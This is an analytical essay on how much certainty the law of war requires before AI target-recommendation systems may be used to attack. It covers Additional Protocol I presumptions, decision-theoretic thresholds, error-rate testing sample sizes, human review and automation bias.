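Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that they are not being used for military action. A haulage firm's lorry would probably count as such an object, but a tank would not.

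Taken literally, the two articles forbid an attack whenever any doubt remains, a standard that no soldier or classifier could meet. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never fought that way, so the question is how much doubt should rule out an attack. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s did not settle this. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to keep the presumption until there were "reasonable grounds" for thinking that a person was about to commit a hostile act. A commentary by three conference participants gives only a minimum standard, that attackers must act on information and not on "mere speculation".

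Several states have qualified the presumption or disputed it. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt", and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation about the commander's duty. The United States never joined the Protocol, and the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual denied that either presumption was customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Schmitt and Schauss think the manual was wrong. The manual still required a decision in good faith and ruled out attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds. The Pentagon's July 2023 revision moved closer to the Protocol, telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military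 objectives.

The British exception for the safety of troops is understandable, but it relaxes the rule when people are most likely to misread a sensor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was heading for their own radar.

### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, planners who have even slight doubt must call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

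"Feasible" usually means practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra computing time or missed targets. The first precaution he lists for a system that recommends targets is to establish its error rate, because nobody can work out the benefit of any other precaution without that figure.

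Wolf gives the example of an improvement that halves the share of wrong flags. If two in ten flags are wrong, the improvement spares ten civilians in every 100 flags. If only one in 100 is wrong, it spares one civilian in every 200 flags. The same delay might therefore be legally required in the first case and not in the second. An army that has never measured its error rate can't make this comparison, so it has little basis for claiming that a precaution wasn't feasible. Wolf adds that if the error rate is extremely high and the reviewers don't correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits.

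The duty also covers finding the target again after classifying it. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Systems that recommend targets often classify a person from data and then look for that person somewhere else, and either step can fail. If the classification is right 95% of the time and the identification on the ground is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, both will be right 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90).

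Lawyers disagree about when the operator of an autonomous weapon must finish verifying its target. If an operator sends a weapon to find any tank in a valley, nobody has yet seen the particular tank it will attack. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) reports that the ICRC expects the operator to fulfil the whole duty of verification before launch. Sari disagrees. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and picking out the individual person or object. He argues that the duty continues after launch because an individual target can't be picked out until the weapon has found something.

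Under the ICRC's view, operators could presumably launch such a weapon only where they already knew that anything matching its target profile would be military. They could plausibly know this when using the Phalanx, a ship's gun that has fired automatically at incoming missiles since 1980, but they would rarely know it about a road with lorries on it. Sari's account seems to describe better how these weapons work, but it leaves part of the verification to software. Good test results before launch are then evidence that the software is reliable, but they don't verify that a particular vehicle is military.

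### Reasonable commanders and near certainty

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by how it turned out. A manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts under a Harvard programme, applies the same idea to doubt. Doubt triggers the presumption if it would cause a "reasonable attacker" in similar circumstances to hold fire.

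An engineer can't set a threshold from that definition, but it does rule out some decisions. With the noisy sensor in the running example, a score of 99.9% can correspond to a true probability of 17%. A commander who knew about the jamming and fired on the score alone would hardly be acting reasonably. If nobody had told her that jamming affects the scores, she might be blameless, but the civilians would be in just as much danger.

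Armed forces sometimes add their own stricter policies, which a government can withdraw as easily as it adopted them. For ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, American rules of engagement required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. The "near certainty" required for strikes in Somalia until 2017 came from the Obama administration's 2013 policy for counterterrorism outside areas of active hostilities.

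Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, comes closest to giving an official percentage. It defines "likely" as starting at 55% and "nearly certain" as 95% to 99%. The targeting policy of 2013 didn't adopt that scale. If it had, it would have allowed up to one mistaken target in 20. The directive also distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, although analysts sometimes mix the two. The same distinction applies to classifiers, because a score of 0.95 may come from a well-tested system or from one that hasn't been tested in fog.

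### A threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory offers a way to calculate the required certainty. Let *p* be the probability that an object is military, C1 the cost of attacking a civilian object by mistake, and C2 the cost of leaving a military one alone. The expected cost of attacking is (1 − *p*) × C1, since the attack is a mistake only if the object is civilian. The expected cost of holding fire is *p* × C2. Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C1 is less than *p* × C2, or

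*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful attack and the harm of a missed target. If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The next table applies several ratios to the running example of 1,000 real targets and 99,000 civilian objects. Its figures are for software that uses the correct probability formula for each sensor, including the noisy one.

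| C1 to C2 | Required probability | Clean sensor: targets attacked | Clean sensor: civilian objects attacked | Noisy sensor: targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 803 | 81 | 97 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 619 | 11 | 8 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 546 | 5 | 3 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 383 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

Someone who considers attacking a civilian object and missing a target equally bad accepts 81 attacks on civilian objects. If they consider the attack 19 times as bad, the number falls to five, and the clean sensor still finds more than half of the targets. The noisy sensor becomes almost useless, as it should if that ratio is right.

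The threshold applies to each object separately, while precision is an average over all the objects the classifier lists as military. The earlier calculation of required false positive rates gave a setting at which the clean sensor finds 74% of targets with a precision of 95%. Most objects on that list are almost certainly military, but one that only just qualifies, with a reading of about 3.36, has a 70% probability of being military. A contract that specifies 95% precision would therefore allow attacks on some objects whose probability of being military is far below 95%.

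The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how a decision to attack weighs a wrongful attack against a missed target. If the score of 0.83 for the lorry in the first section is calibrated, the odds that the lorry is military are 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. An officer who attacks it on that evidence alone is implicitly treating a wrongful attack as less than five times as bad as a missed target. Lavender's list had a reported precision of 90%, so attacking everyone on it without other evidence makes sense only if a wrongful attack is less than nine times as bad as a missed target.

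Besides attacking or holding fire, the officer can often look again. Suppose wrongly striking a civilian vehicle counts as 19 times as bad as missing a military one, and a vehicle is 97% likely to be military. With the loss from a missed target set at 1, attacking has an expected loss of 0.03 × 19 = 0.57, and holding fire has one of 0.97. A second pass by the drone would settle the question, but a vehicle escapes during one pass in five, so the expected loss is 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.19. The second pass is therefore the best choice, even though the vehicle is over the 95% threshold. Attacking at once would be better only above about 99%. The duty to verify similarly requires a feasible check even when the evidence already looks strong.

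### Schmitt and Schauss's formulas

Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reached nearly the same formula by a different route. Schmitt and Schauss propose that an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

V(DE) × P(DE) > V(UH) × P(UH)

Here V(DE) is the value of the desired military effect and P(DE) the probability of achieving it. V(UH) is the weight given to the harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and P(UH) is the probability of that harm. They break the two probabilities down further:

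P(DE) = P(TI) × P(KD) × N(KD)

P(UH) = P(TM) × P(KD)

P(TI) is the probability that the target is correctly identified, and P(TM) is the probability that it is misidentified. P(KD) is the probability that the weapon kills or damages what it is aimed at. N(KD) describes how closely that damage is tied to the effect the commander wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader may achieve little if a deputy takes over the next day.

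If P(KD) is the same on both sides and N(KD) is 1, the inequality reduces to P(TI) > V(UH) / (V(UH) + V(DE)), which is the cost-ratio threshold in different notation. The extra terms can change this threshold. At a ratio of 19 to 1, if destroying the target has only half the hoped-for effect, the required probability rises from 95% to 19/19.5, or 97.4%. P(KD) can also differ between the two sides. If planners mistake an ordinary house for a hardened bunker, the bomb is more likely to destroy the house than it would have been to destroy the bunker, which also raises the threshold.

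Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply the formulas mechanically, because commanders can't put exact numbers on the value of an attack. They offer the formulas as a way of thinking and decline to name a threshold of certainty.

A more serious problem is that their formula sets no minimum probability that the target is lawful. If the military effect is worth four times the harm of a mistake, the formula permits an attack at any probability above 20%, even when the person is almost four times as likely to be a civilian as a lawful target. That is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1). They accept that an attack can't rest on speculation, but this doesn't rule out attacks at such low probabilities, because an estimate of 20% may be well founded.

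The legal scholar Adil Haque sets a minimum level of certainty that no military value can lower. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his view, the attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, based on reliable evidence that clearly outweighs the contrary evidence. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what is at stake. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting isn't possible, while an attack on a clerk in the same group might require near certainty. Haque reasons that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. But without such a minimum, the presumption of civilian status would disappear whenever a target was valuable enough.

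The scholar Geoffrey Corn borrows his levels of certainty from American rules on police searches. He would accept "reasonable suspicion" for enemy soldiers and military equipment, but require "probable cause" for objects normally in civilian use and a preponderance of evidence for civilians taking part in hostilities. This scheme suits a target classifier less well than a soldier who can see that an object is a tank and wonders only whether it is still in use. The standard depends on the object's class, which is in doubt when a classifier is used. If software mislabels a tracked excavator as a tank, the standard for attacking it drops from probable cause to reasonable suspicion.

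### Whether the standard should be a number

The best argument for a numerical standard is that the software already uses one. If lawyers and commanders didn't choose the classifier's threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9, an engineer did. A stated number also lets outsiders check compliance. They can test a supplier's claim that at least 95% of the objects scoring above a threshold are military, but not a claim that its product meets the standard of a reasonable commander. Words can also hide disagreement, since two officers may both demand "reasonable certainty" when one means 70% and the other 95%.

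Opponents reply that people tend to stop thinking once they have a number. During the Vietnam War, American officials rated the security of villages with a data system that depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Later, American forces limited the number of civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike without higher approval. These limits were procedural and did not define what was lawful, but critics argue that they made deaths below the limit seem acceptable in advance. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. A 95% rule for target classifiers could easily have the same effect if people stop questioning a strike once they see a score of 0.96.

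That is a real danger, and the earlier sections give some evidence for it, since the score can be badly wrong without any sign on the screen. But it is mainly a reason not to treat a high score as sufficient grounds for an attack, and a rule can forbid attacks below 95% without permitting every attack above it.

A deeper objection, shared by most of the legal authorities, is that the required certainty depends on circumstances that no table can list in advance. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC said that the standard must reflect "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". It listed the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. An operator looking at a screen may be equally unsure about a missile launcher preparing to fire on a town and a parked supply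 lorry, but waiting is far more dangerous in the first case.

The cost-ratio formula can accommodate this and still give a number, because urgency raises C2 and lowers the threshold. If the ratio for the lorry is 99 to 1 and the ratio for the launcher is 9 to 1, the thresholds are 99% and 90%. But the formula can't supply the ratio itself. Reasonable people will disagree about how many missed lorries equal one dead driver, and some will refuse to make the comparison at all. Delegates raised the same complaint in the 1970s about proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must be weighed against military advantage, and states adopted that rule anyway.

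The phrase "can reasonably be achieved" could also be read loosely, letting the standard fall whenever a sensor got worse, so that jamming would make weaker evidence acceptable. In the cost-ratio formula, jamming lowers *p* but leaves the threshold unchanged. That seems the better rule, since an opponent's jamming doesn't make a civilian's life worth less. An army could publish a minimum probability for each class of target and let commanders raise it but not lower it. To accept this, Britain would have to give up some of the freedom it reserved for protecting its troops.

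### Evidence about a class and evidence about one vehicle

Some critics would object to relying on a classifier's score even if it were calibrated. A score of 0.95 would then mean that 95 of 100 similar vehicles were military, but any one vehicle could be among the other five. These critics argue that there is no evidence specific to its driver that he is a lawful target.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) takes the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge has to "track" the facts and applies it to weapons. On this view, a soldier knows that a person is a civilian only if she would not believe it if it were false. In one example, a soldier concludes that someone is a civilian because the charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The belief may be true, but the charity also treats wounded fighters, so the soldier would have believed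 the same about a fighter.

In a district where 95% of the vehicles are military, a vehicle chosen at random satisfies a 19 to 1 ratio without any sensor data. An officer who fired on that basis would fire just as readily on a baker's van. The probability is correct, but it isn't based on any evidence about the particular vehicle. If such an attack were lawful, the presumption of civilian status would seem to offer little protection.

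The reply is that all identification relies on features that many individuals share. Wolf points out that even a uniform is only a proxy for military status, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, not because of what they wear. If shared features never counted as evidence about an individual, an army could attack only soldiers whose identities it knew.

The objection therefore doesn't hold against all classifiers, but it does identify a fault in some. The false positive rate measures how often the system would have flagged a vehicle that wasn't a target, so the factor by which a flag raises the odds that it's a target shows how much the system's answer depends on the vehicle itself. That factor is 819 for the clean sensor and about 11 for the noisy one, and would be 1 for a flag based only on the district. A standard could require a minimum factor as well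 as a minimum probability, so that the evidence had to come partly from the vehicle.

A high factor isn't enough if the features are poorly chosen. According to press reports, the features Lavender used included membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. In a war that forces families to move repeatedly, a change of address distinguishes militants from civilians much less well than in peacetime, so a factor measured before the war would overstate the evidence.

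### The comparison with human error

Supporters of these systems often argue that software should be allowed if it makes fewer mistakes than people. Devitt and colleagues describe human errors, such as linking intelligence to the wrong place or person. They note that American forces in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. If a machine would have made half as many of these mistakes, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

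The argument also has some legal weight. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must produce more false positives than people, and he counts the choice between human and automated classification among the precautions an attacker must consider. If an available classifier were shown to be safer and using it carried little military disadvantage, the duty to do everything feasible might require an army to use it.

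It is difficult to show that the software is safer than people. A fair trial would give both the same objects in the same conditions, including bad weather and jamming, and would count false positives separately from other errors. People did better in the published comparison for Maven, but it did not count false positives separately, and the records of past incidents cover only targets that people chose.

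Even a classifier with a proven advantage over human analysts may not reduce the number of civilians attacked. Suppose analysts have time to examine 5,000 of the 100,000 objects in the running example, 4,950 of them civilian, and wrongly flag 0.2% of those, or about ten. The clean-sensor classifier has half their false positive rate, but it examines everything and flags 99 civilian objects. It also finds many more real targets, and only a ninth of its list is civilian, compared with a fifth of the analysts' list if they detect 81.9% of the 50 real targets they examine. The classifier may save lives if the army would otherwise have shelled the whole district, but if the army would have left alone the targets its analysts never saw, about 90 more civilian objects come under attack.

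Software also repeats its mistakes. An analyst who misjudges one lorry may judge the next correctly, but a classifier that mistakes one lorry for an army vehicle will probably do the same with every lorry of that model until somebody notices. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do on their worst day. A comparison of software with people should include that worst case as well as the average.

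### The call to halt AI target recommendations

The British organisation Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place (Guyot and Moyes, 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). It says those rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse the use of their personal data in such systems, and oblige states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm these cause.

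Guyot and Moyes see a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and they think harm in real wars should count for more than the protection that states claim the technology will give civilians in imagined ones. They put the burden of proof in the right place, since people who propose to use a system for killing ought to show that it works. But their short statement gives no figures for the pattern, and the Somali data discussed earlier can't be used to separate the effect of software from that of looser rules.

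Another part of their argument doesn't depend on error rates. They object to processing whole populations as data and labelling people for violence, which even a perfect classifier would do. They also hold that the law of war is built around human beings making morally engaged decisions. Someone who accepts this argument won't be satisfied by a threshold of 95% or 99.9%, or by better test results. The usual reply is that armies already sort people into targets and non-targets, often badly, and that being misidentified by a person is no better for those killed than being misidentified by a machine. At Minab, the error began in a database that people had failed to update, and halting AI recommendations would not remove older sources of error like this one.

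A halt needn't cover every use of the software. Devitt and colleagues propose "protective AI" that looks for hospitals, aid workers and other protected people and objects and warns the attacker about them. If such a system raises a false alarm, the army misses a target, but no civilian is attacked. A false alarm is therefore less harmful than a missed detection, the reverse of the usual case, so much weaker evidence would justify acting on a warning. If attacking a civilian is judged 19 times as bad as missing a target, an attack should stop once the probability that the target is civilian exceeds 5%.

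### American policy, the ICRC and the UN talks

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which Sari still cites in the version of 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so a weapon that is wrong one time in ten could comply if no better design were available. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may change this wording.

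The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews. Sari adds that in the ICRC's view nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. A weapon with an average false positive rate of 0.1% may still be unpredictable if nobody knows its rate under jamming. A ban on targeting people would remove the target class in which military and civilian examples overlap most. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, gave a related reason in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). She doubts that these weapons can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender.

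Governments still disagree about whether new rules should be binding. In October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution, supported by 163 states, that called for negotiations on an instrument. Before the November conference in Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel signalled that they would oppose binding rules, and the United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines instead. The conference settled on two years of work by government experts, who will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as a compromise reached after midnight on the last night.

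Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, but states have not yet agreed on a protocol with specific prohibitions and restrictions for them, so no treaty sets an acceptable error rate. The experts could propose one, but the talks are supposed to proceed by consensus, so a single government could block it.

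## Testing for the required error rate and limiting use in the field

A classifier that flags 0.5% of civilian vehicles has an 8% chance of producing no false positives in a test on 500 of them. Its supplier could then truthfully report "no false positives", although the rate is five times the 0.1% in the running example. That result is useful only if the supplier also reports how many vehicles were tested and how the testers chose them.

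### How many trials a claimed rate needs

If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5% for a classifier exactly at the limit. Patel and Jung use the same calculation for their car detectors:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

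For small rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3 / *f*. The table gives this number for the clean sensor's 0.1% rate and for the two stricter rates worked out earlier for a base rate of 1%. The last two columns show how many trials are needed if testers see one or two false positives.

| Rate to rule out | Purpose | Trials with no false positives | Trials with one | Trials with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
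| 0.1% | Clean sensor's claimed rate | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.044% | 95% precision | 6,900 | 10,900 | 14,500 |
| 0.0084% | 99% precision | 35,800 | 56,800 | 75,300 |

The calculation uses the unrounded rates, 0.0435% and 0.00836%. Halving the rate doubles the number of trials needed. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by less, from 3,000 to about 4,600 for a rate of 0.1%.

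A classifier needs a true false positive rate well below the 0.1% limit to have a good chance of passing, so a buyer who needs proof of 0.1% has to order a considerably better one. If the true rate is 0.05%, the classifier gets through 3,000 trials without a false positive only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. The clean sensor, with a rate of exactly 0.1%, would typically flag about three of the 3,000 vehicles and fail.

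Passing the test is weaker evidence if the supplier has tried several versions. A classifier with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing by luck, so if a supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The buyer should ask how many versions failed.

These trials use only civilian vehicles, so a classifier that never flags anything would pass them all. Testers need real targets as well, though far fewer. If the classifier detects 82 of 100 targets, its detection rate is probably between 73% and 89%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

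### What counts as one trial

Testers who film 100 civilian vehicles for one second each, at 30 frames a second, have 3,000 images. But if the classifier's mistakes come from the vehicles themselves, it will give the same answer for all 30 frames of a vehicle, so the testers have only 100 independent trials. If there are no false positives, they can conclude only that the false positive rate is below about 3%. That limit is 30 times the 0.1% they could claim from 3,000 independent images.

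If fresh noise in each frame causes some of the errors, the 3,000 frames count as more than 100 trials. A common approximation from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of trials by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same vehicle. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as about 194 trials. However, testers who have seen no errors can't estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each vehicle as one trial.

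Even counting each vehicle as a separate test can overstate the evidence. Suppose 3,000 lorries belong to only 40 models, and the classifier treats all lorries of one model alike. A perfect result then shows only that it would mistake fewer than about 7% of models for military ones. The share of lorries it mistakes could be much higher in a town where one unfamiliar model makes up half the traffic.

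Patel and Jung found the same problem with whole recordings. Some of their 20-second scenes came from the same continuous drive, with the same car, day and weather, so there may be fewer independent trials than scenes. They also point out that splitting the frames randomly can put near-duplicates in the training and test data, which inflates the score.

### A separate test for each condition

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one condition. If testers use 2,700 civilian vehicles in clear weather and 300 in fog, a classifier that wrongly flags none in clear weather but 0.5% in fog has a 22% chance of passing without a false positive. If it passed, civilians would face five times the permitted rate during a foggy week.

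Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and jamming on or off make 18 combinations, or 54,000 trials at 3,000 each. Even that is too few for 95% confidence in all 18 results together, because each test adds a chance of a lucky pass. Patel and Jung divide the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of results that the safety argument relies on. That raises the requirement to about 5,900 trials per combination, or 106,000 in all.

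Showing that a classifier is unsafe takes much less testing than proving it safe, which could take years. With the noisy sensor at its old threshold, the false positive rate is 6.1%, so a test on 50 civilian vehicles has a 96% chance of producing at least one false positive. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be only 5%. An army with 50 vehicles and a jammer could therefore discover in a morning that its classifier is unsafe under that kind of jamming, so it has little excuse for skipping the test.

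The testers should also over-represent rare conditions in their recordings. If a district has ten foggy days a year, a test that matches the local climate will contain very little fog. Extra foggy recordings distort the average error rate, but the testers need them to measure the error rate in fog.

### What simulated data can show

Simulation seems to solve the problem of getting enough test objects, since a computer can generate 35,800 lorries overnight. Engineers also know the true class of every simulated object and can change one factor at a time, such as the viewing angle or the strength of the noise. This makes simulation useful for finding faults. If a classifier flags a simulated bus whenever the sun is low, engineers can test whether it makes the same error with a real bus.

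But a simulated test with no false positives limits the error rate only for the objects and conditions in the simulator. One million simulated civilian vehicles without a false positive would put the simulated rate below 0.0003%. If the simulator omits local vans that make up 0.5% of real traffic, and the classifier flags a fifth of them as targets, the real rate is still at least 0.1%, even if another million vehicles are simulated without those vans.

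Engineers can check part of this gap by filming real vehicles, simulating the same vehicles from the same positions and comparing the classifier's results on the real and simulated footage. The check is necessary because a classifier can do well on simulated images and worse on real ones, as the radar networks described earlier did. Such checks seem to be rare in a related field of military AI, reinforcement learning for defence decisions, in which software learns by trial and error. A NATO research group that included Vasankari reviewed 20 studies in this field. All 20 used simulation for training, nearly all with a simulator built for the purpose, and none validated its results in the real world.

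### Test policy and test capacity

Two Pentagon instructions set most of the general rules for testing. As Vasankari summarises them, Instruction 5000.89 (2020) covers testing for every way the Pentagon buys equipment, and Instruction 5000.98 (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests. The 2024 instruction calls for a scientific test plan, a sequence of tests analysed with Bayesian or similar methods, and an assessment that combines developmental, cyber and operational evidence.

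Bayesian methods let testers carry evidence forward from one stage to the next, which can save a lot of work. If they count a clean simulation as 2,000 real trials, they need only about 1,000 field trials to support an error rate below 0.1%. But the figure of 2,000 is a judgment, and the right figure may be close to zero if the simulator doesn't include the local vans. Anyone reading such a test report should ask what the result would be without the simulated evidence.

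These are rules about method. A plan with 300 trials and one with 30,000 could both follow them as Vasankari describes them.

Allied policy is less detailed in Vasankari's account. Finland's 2024 defence report requires a human to decide to use lethal force, but accepts that a live communications link isn't always necessary. Advisers to the Dutch government wrote in 2015 that meaningful human control includes testing the weapon in a realistic operational environment. The EU's AI Act requires risk management and human oversight for high-risk civilian systems but exempts military ones, so Vasankari expects armed forces to adapt civilian standards.

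The car industry's standards are in some ways more specific. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify and report cases where an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its inputs. An equivalent military rule would require a supplier to report if its classifier passed in clear weather but failed in rain.

Tests need data as well as money and staff. Vasankari reports in 2026 that armed forces still lack common benchmarks, and that their data are scarce, often secret and scattered over separate systems. For his sonar study, the Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks. Even if every image had shown a different harmless object and the classifier had made no errors, the images could have supported no stronger claim than a false positive rate below 0.23%. The best model labelled 73% of objects correctly in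 a three-class task.

### Deciding where and when to use the system

The first step is to list the conditions that the tests covered. For a drone, these would include the sensor, height, viewing angle, range, weather, terrain, types of local vehicle and kinds of jamming. Patel and Jung give a useful rule for each condition. If the tests show that the system meets its error limit, engineers may use it there, provided it also finds enough real objects. If they show that it misses the limit, engineers need to set a new threshold or exclude the condition. If the result is inconclusive, they need to collect more data and treat the condition as unverified in the meantime. This last requirement is probably the hardest to follow in a war, when a commander may treat a lack of evidence of a problem as permission to use the system.

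In practice, the system has to detect when its sensor has become noisy, because a single threshold strict enough for every condition would miss too many targets. In the running example, a threshold of 6.18 keeps false positives at or below 0.1% for both the clean and the noisy sensor. But with the clean sensor, the system would then find only 1.5% of targets, compared with 81.9% at the normal threshold.

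Some departures from the tested conditions are easy to detect. The drone measures its height and viewing angle, so software can block classification outside the tested range. Jamming or a fault may be visible only in the share of objects flagged, which rises about sevenfold when the noise doubles. An alarm that sounds at seven or more flags in 200 objects would detect the doubled noise 98% of the time. At 100,000 objects a day, collecting those 200 would take about three minutes, and there would be roughly one false alarm a day.

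In those three minutes, the noisy sensor flags about 12 civilian objects. If a weapon fires on each one immediately, the alarm comes too late to protect them. The system should hold its flags until it has checked the whole batch, or at least withdraw the recent ones when the alarm sounds. Each day, a unit could also repeat the 50-vehicle test described above by driving known civilian vehicles past the sensor.

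When the alarm sounds, the safer response is to withdraw the classifier until somebody has found the cause. Abstaining on the least certain objects isn't enough, because the earlier calibration figures showed that noise also produces very confident wrong answers. The commander needs to decide before the mission whether the classifier will be withdrawn and who may switch it back on. Otherwise these decisions fall to people who are under attack and have just lost one of their sources of information.

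### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose reviewers reject 80% of wrong flags and keep 95% of right ones, and their errors are independent of the classifier's. Review then multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Precision rises from 89% to 97.5% for the clean sensor and from 10% to 35% for the noisy one. At 35%, the flags that pass review still include about two civilian objects for every real target.

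The table shows what happens to the noisy sensor's flags when the reviewers are less independent.

| Review | Wrong flags left (of 6,060) | Right flags left (of 675) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,060 | 675 | 10% |
| One independent reviewer | 1,212 | 641 | 35% |
| Two independent reviewers | 242 | 609 | 72% |
| One reviewer, same degraded image | 3,636 | 641 | 15% |
| Two reviewers, same degraded image | 3,151 | 609 | 16% |
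| One reviewer who approves half the flags unexamined | 3,636 | 658 | 15% |
| One reviewer who approves nine-tenths unexamined | 5,575 | 672 | 11% |

The rows for the same degraded image assume that half of the civilian objects look military in it. A reviewer who sees only the image could not reject those objects, however careful the review. A second reviewer therefore adds almost nothing, and precision could not exceed about 18% even if every reviewer kept all the real targets. Money for a second reviewer would be better spent on a second source, such as a ground report.

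Noise also leaves reviewers less time for each flag. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have about five minutes for each of the clean sensor's 918 daily flags, but only 43 seconds for each of the noisy sensor's 6,735. They have the least time when the images are worst, so a unit that measured the 80% rejection rate on a quiet, clear day shouldn't expect the same rate in noisy conditions.

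### Experiments on automation bias

The last two rows of the table represent automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They note that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Their cases include accidents with Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls automation bias the chief danger in how people and machines work together, and considers it more important than the machines' growing autonomy.

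*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries made decisions in national security scenarios. The researchers predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that people who knew least about AI would distrust it most, that people with a little knowledge would trust it too much, and that this bias would level off among those who knew more. The results strongly supported the theory, especially the part about knowledge. If the pattern holds among soldiers, a one-hour introduction to a targeting system might make a reviewer worse at catching its mistakes.

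In May 2025, researchers gave a similar exercise to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets had to identify a target in an imaginary military task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

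That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. Cadets differ from the public in more than training, since they chose a military career and the academy selected them. Both experiments were also surveys, so participants weren't tired or under fire, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone.

A survey also can't establish the 80% rejection rate for a particular unit. The unit's supervisors could measure that rate by mixing flags on known civilian vehicles into the reviewers' normal work. A hundred such flags would be enough to tell a reviewer who rejects 80% of them from one who approves nearly all of them. The flags would also give reviewers some practice at finding errors, which they may otherwise see too rarely to stay alert.

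### The paradox of reliability and oversight

Vasankari argues that careful oversight and reliable software undermine each other. Armed forces will adopt a system only if they believe it is very reliable, preferably better than a person. But people who believe that have little reason to question its answers, although they are supposed to under law and policy. A reviewer who questions everything removes the system's advantage in speed, while one who approves everything becomes what he calls a "surrogate scapegoat" for its mistakes.

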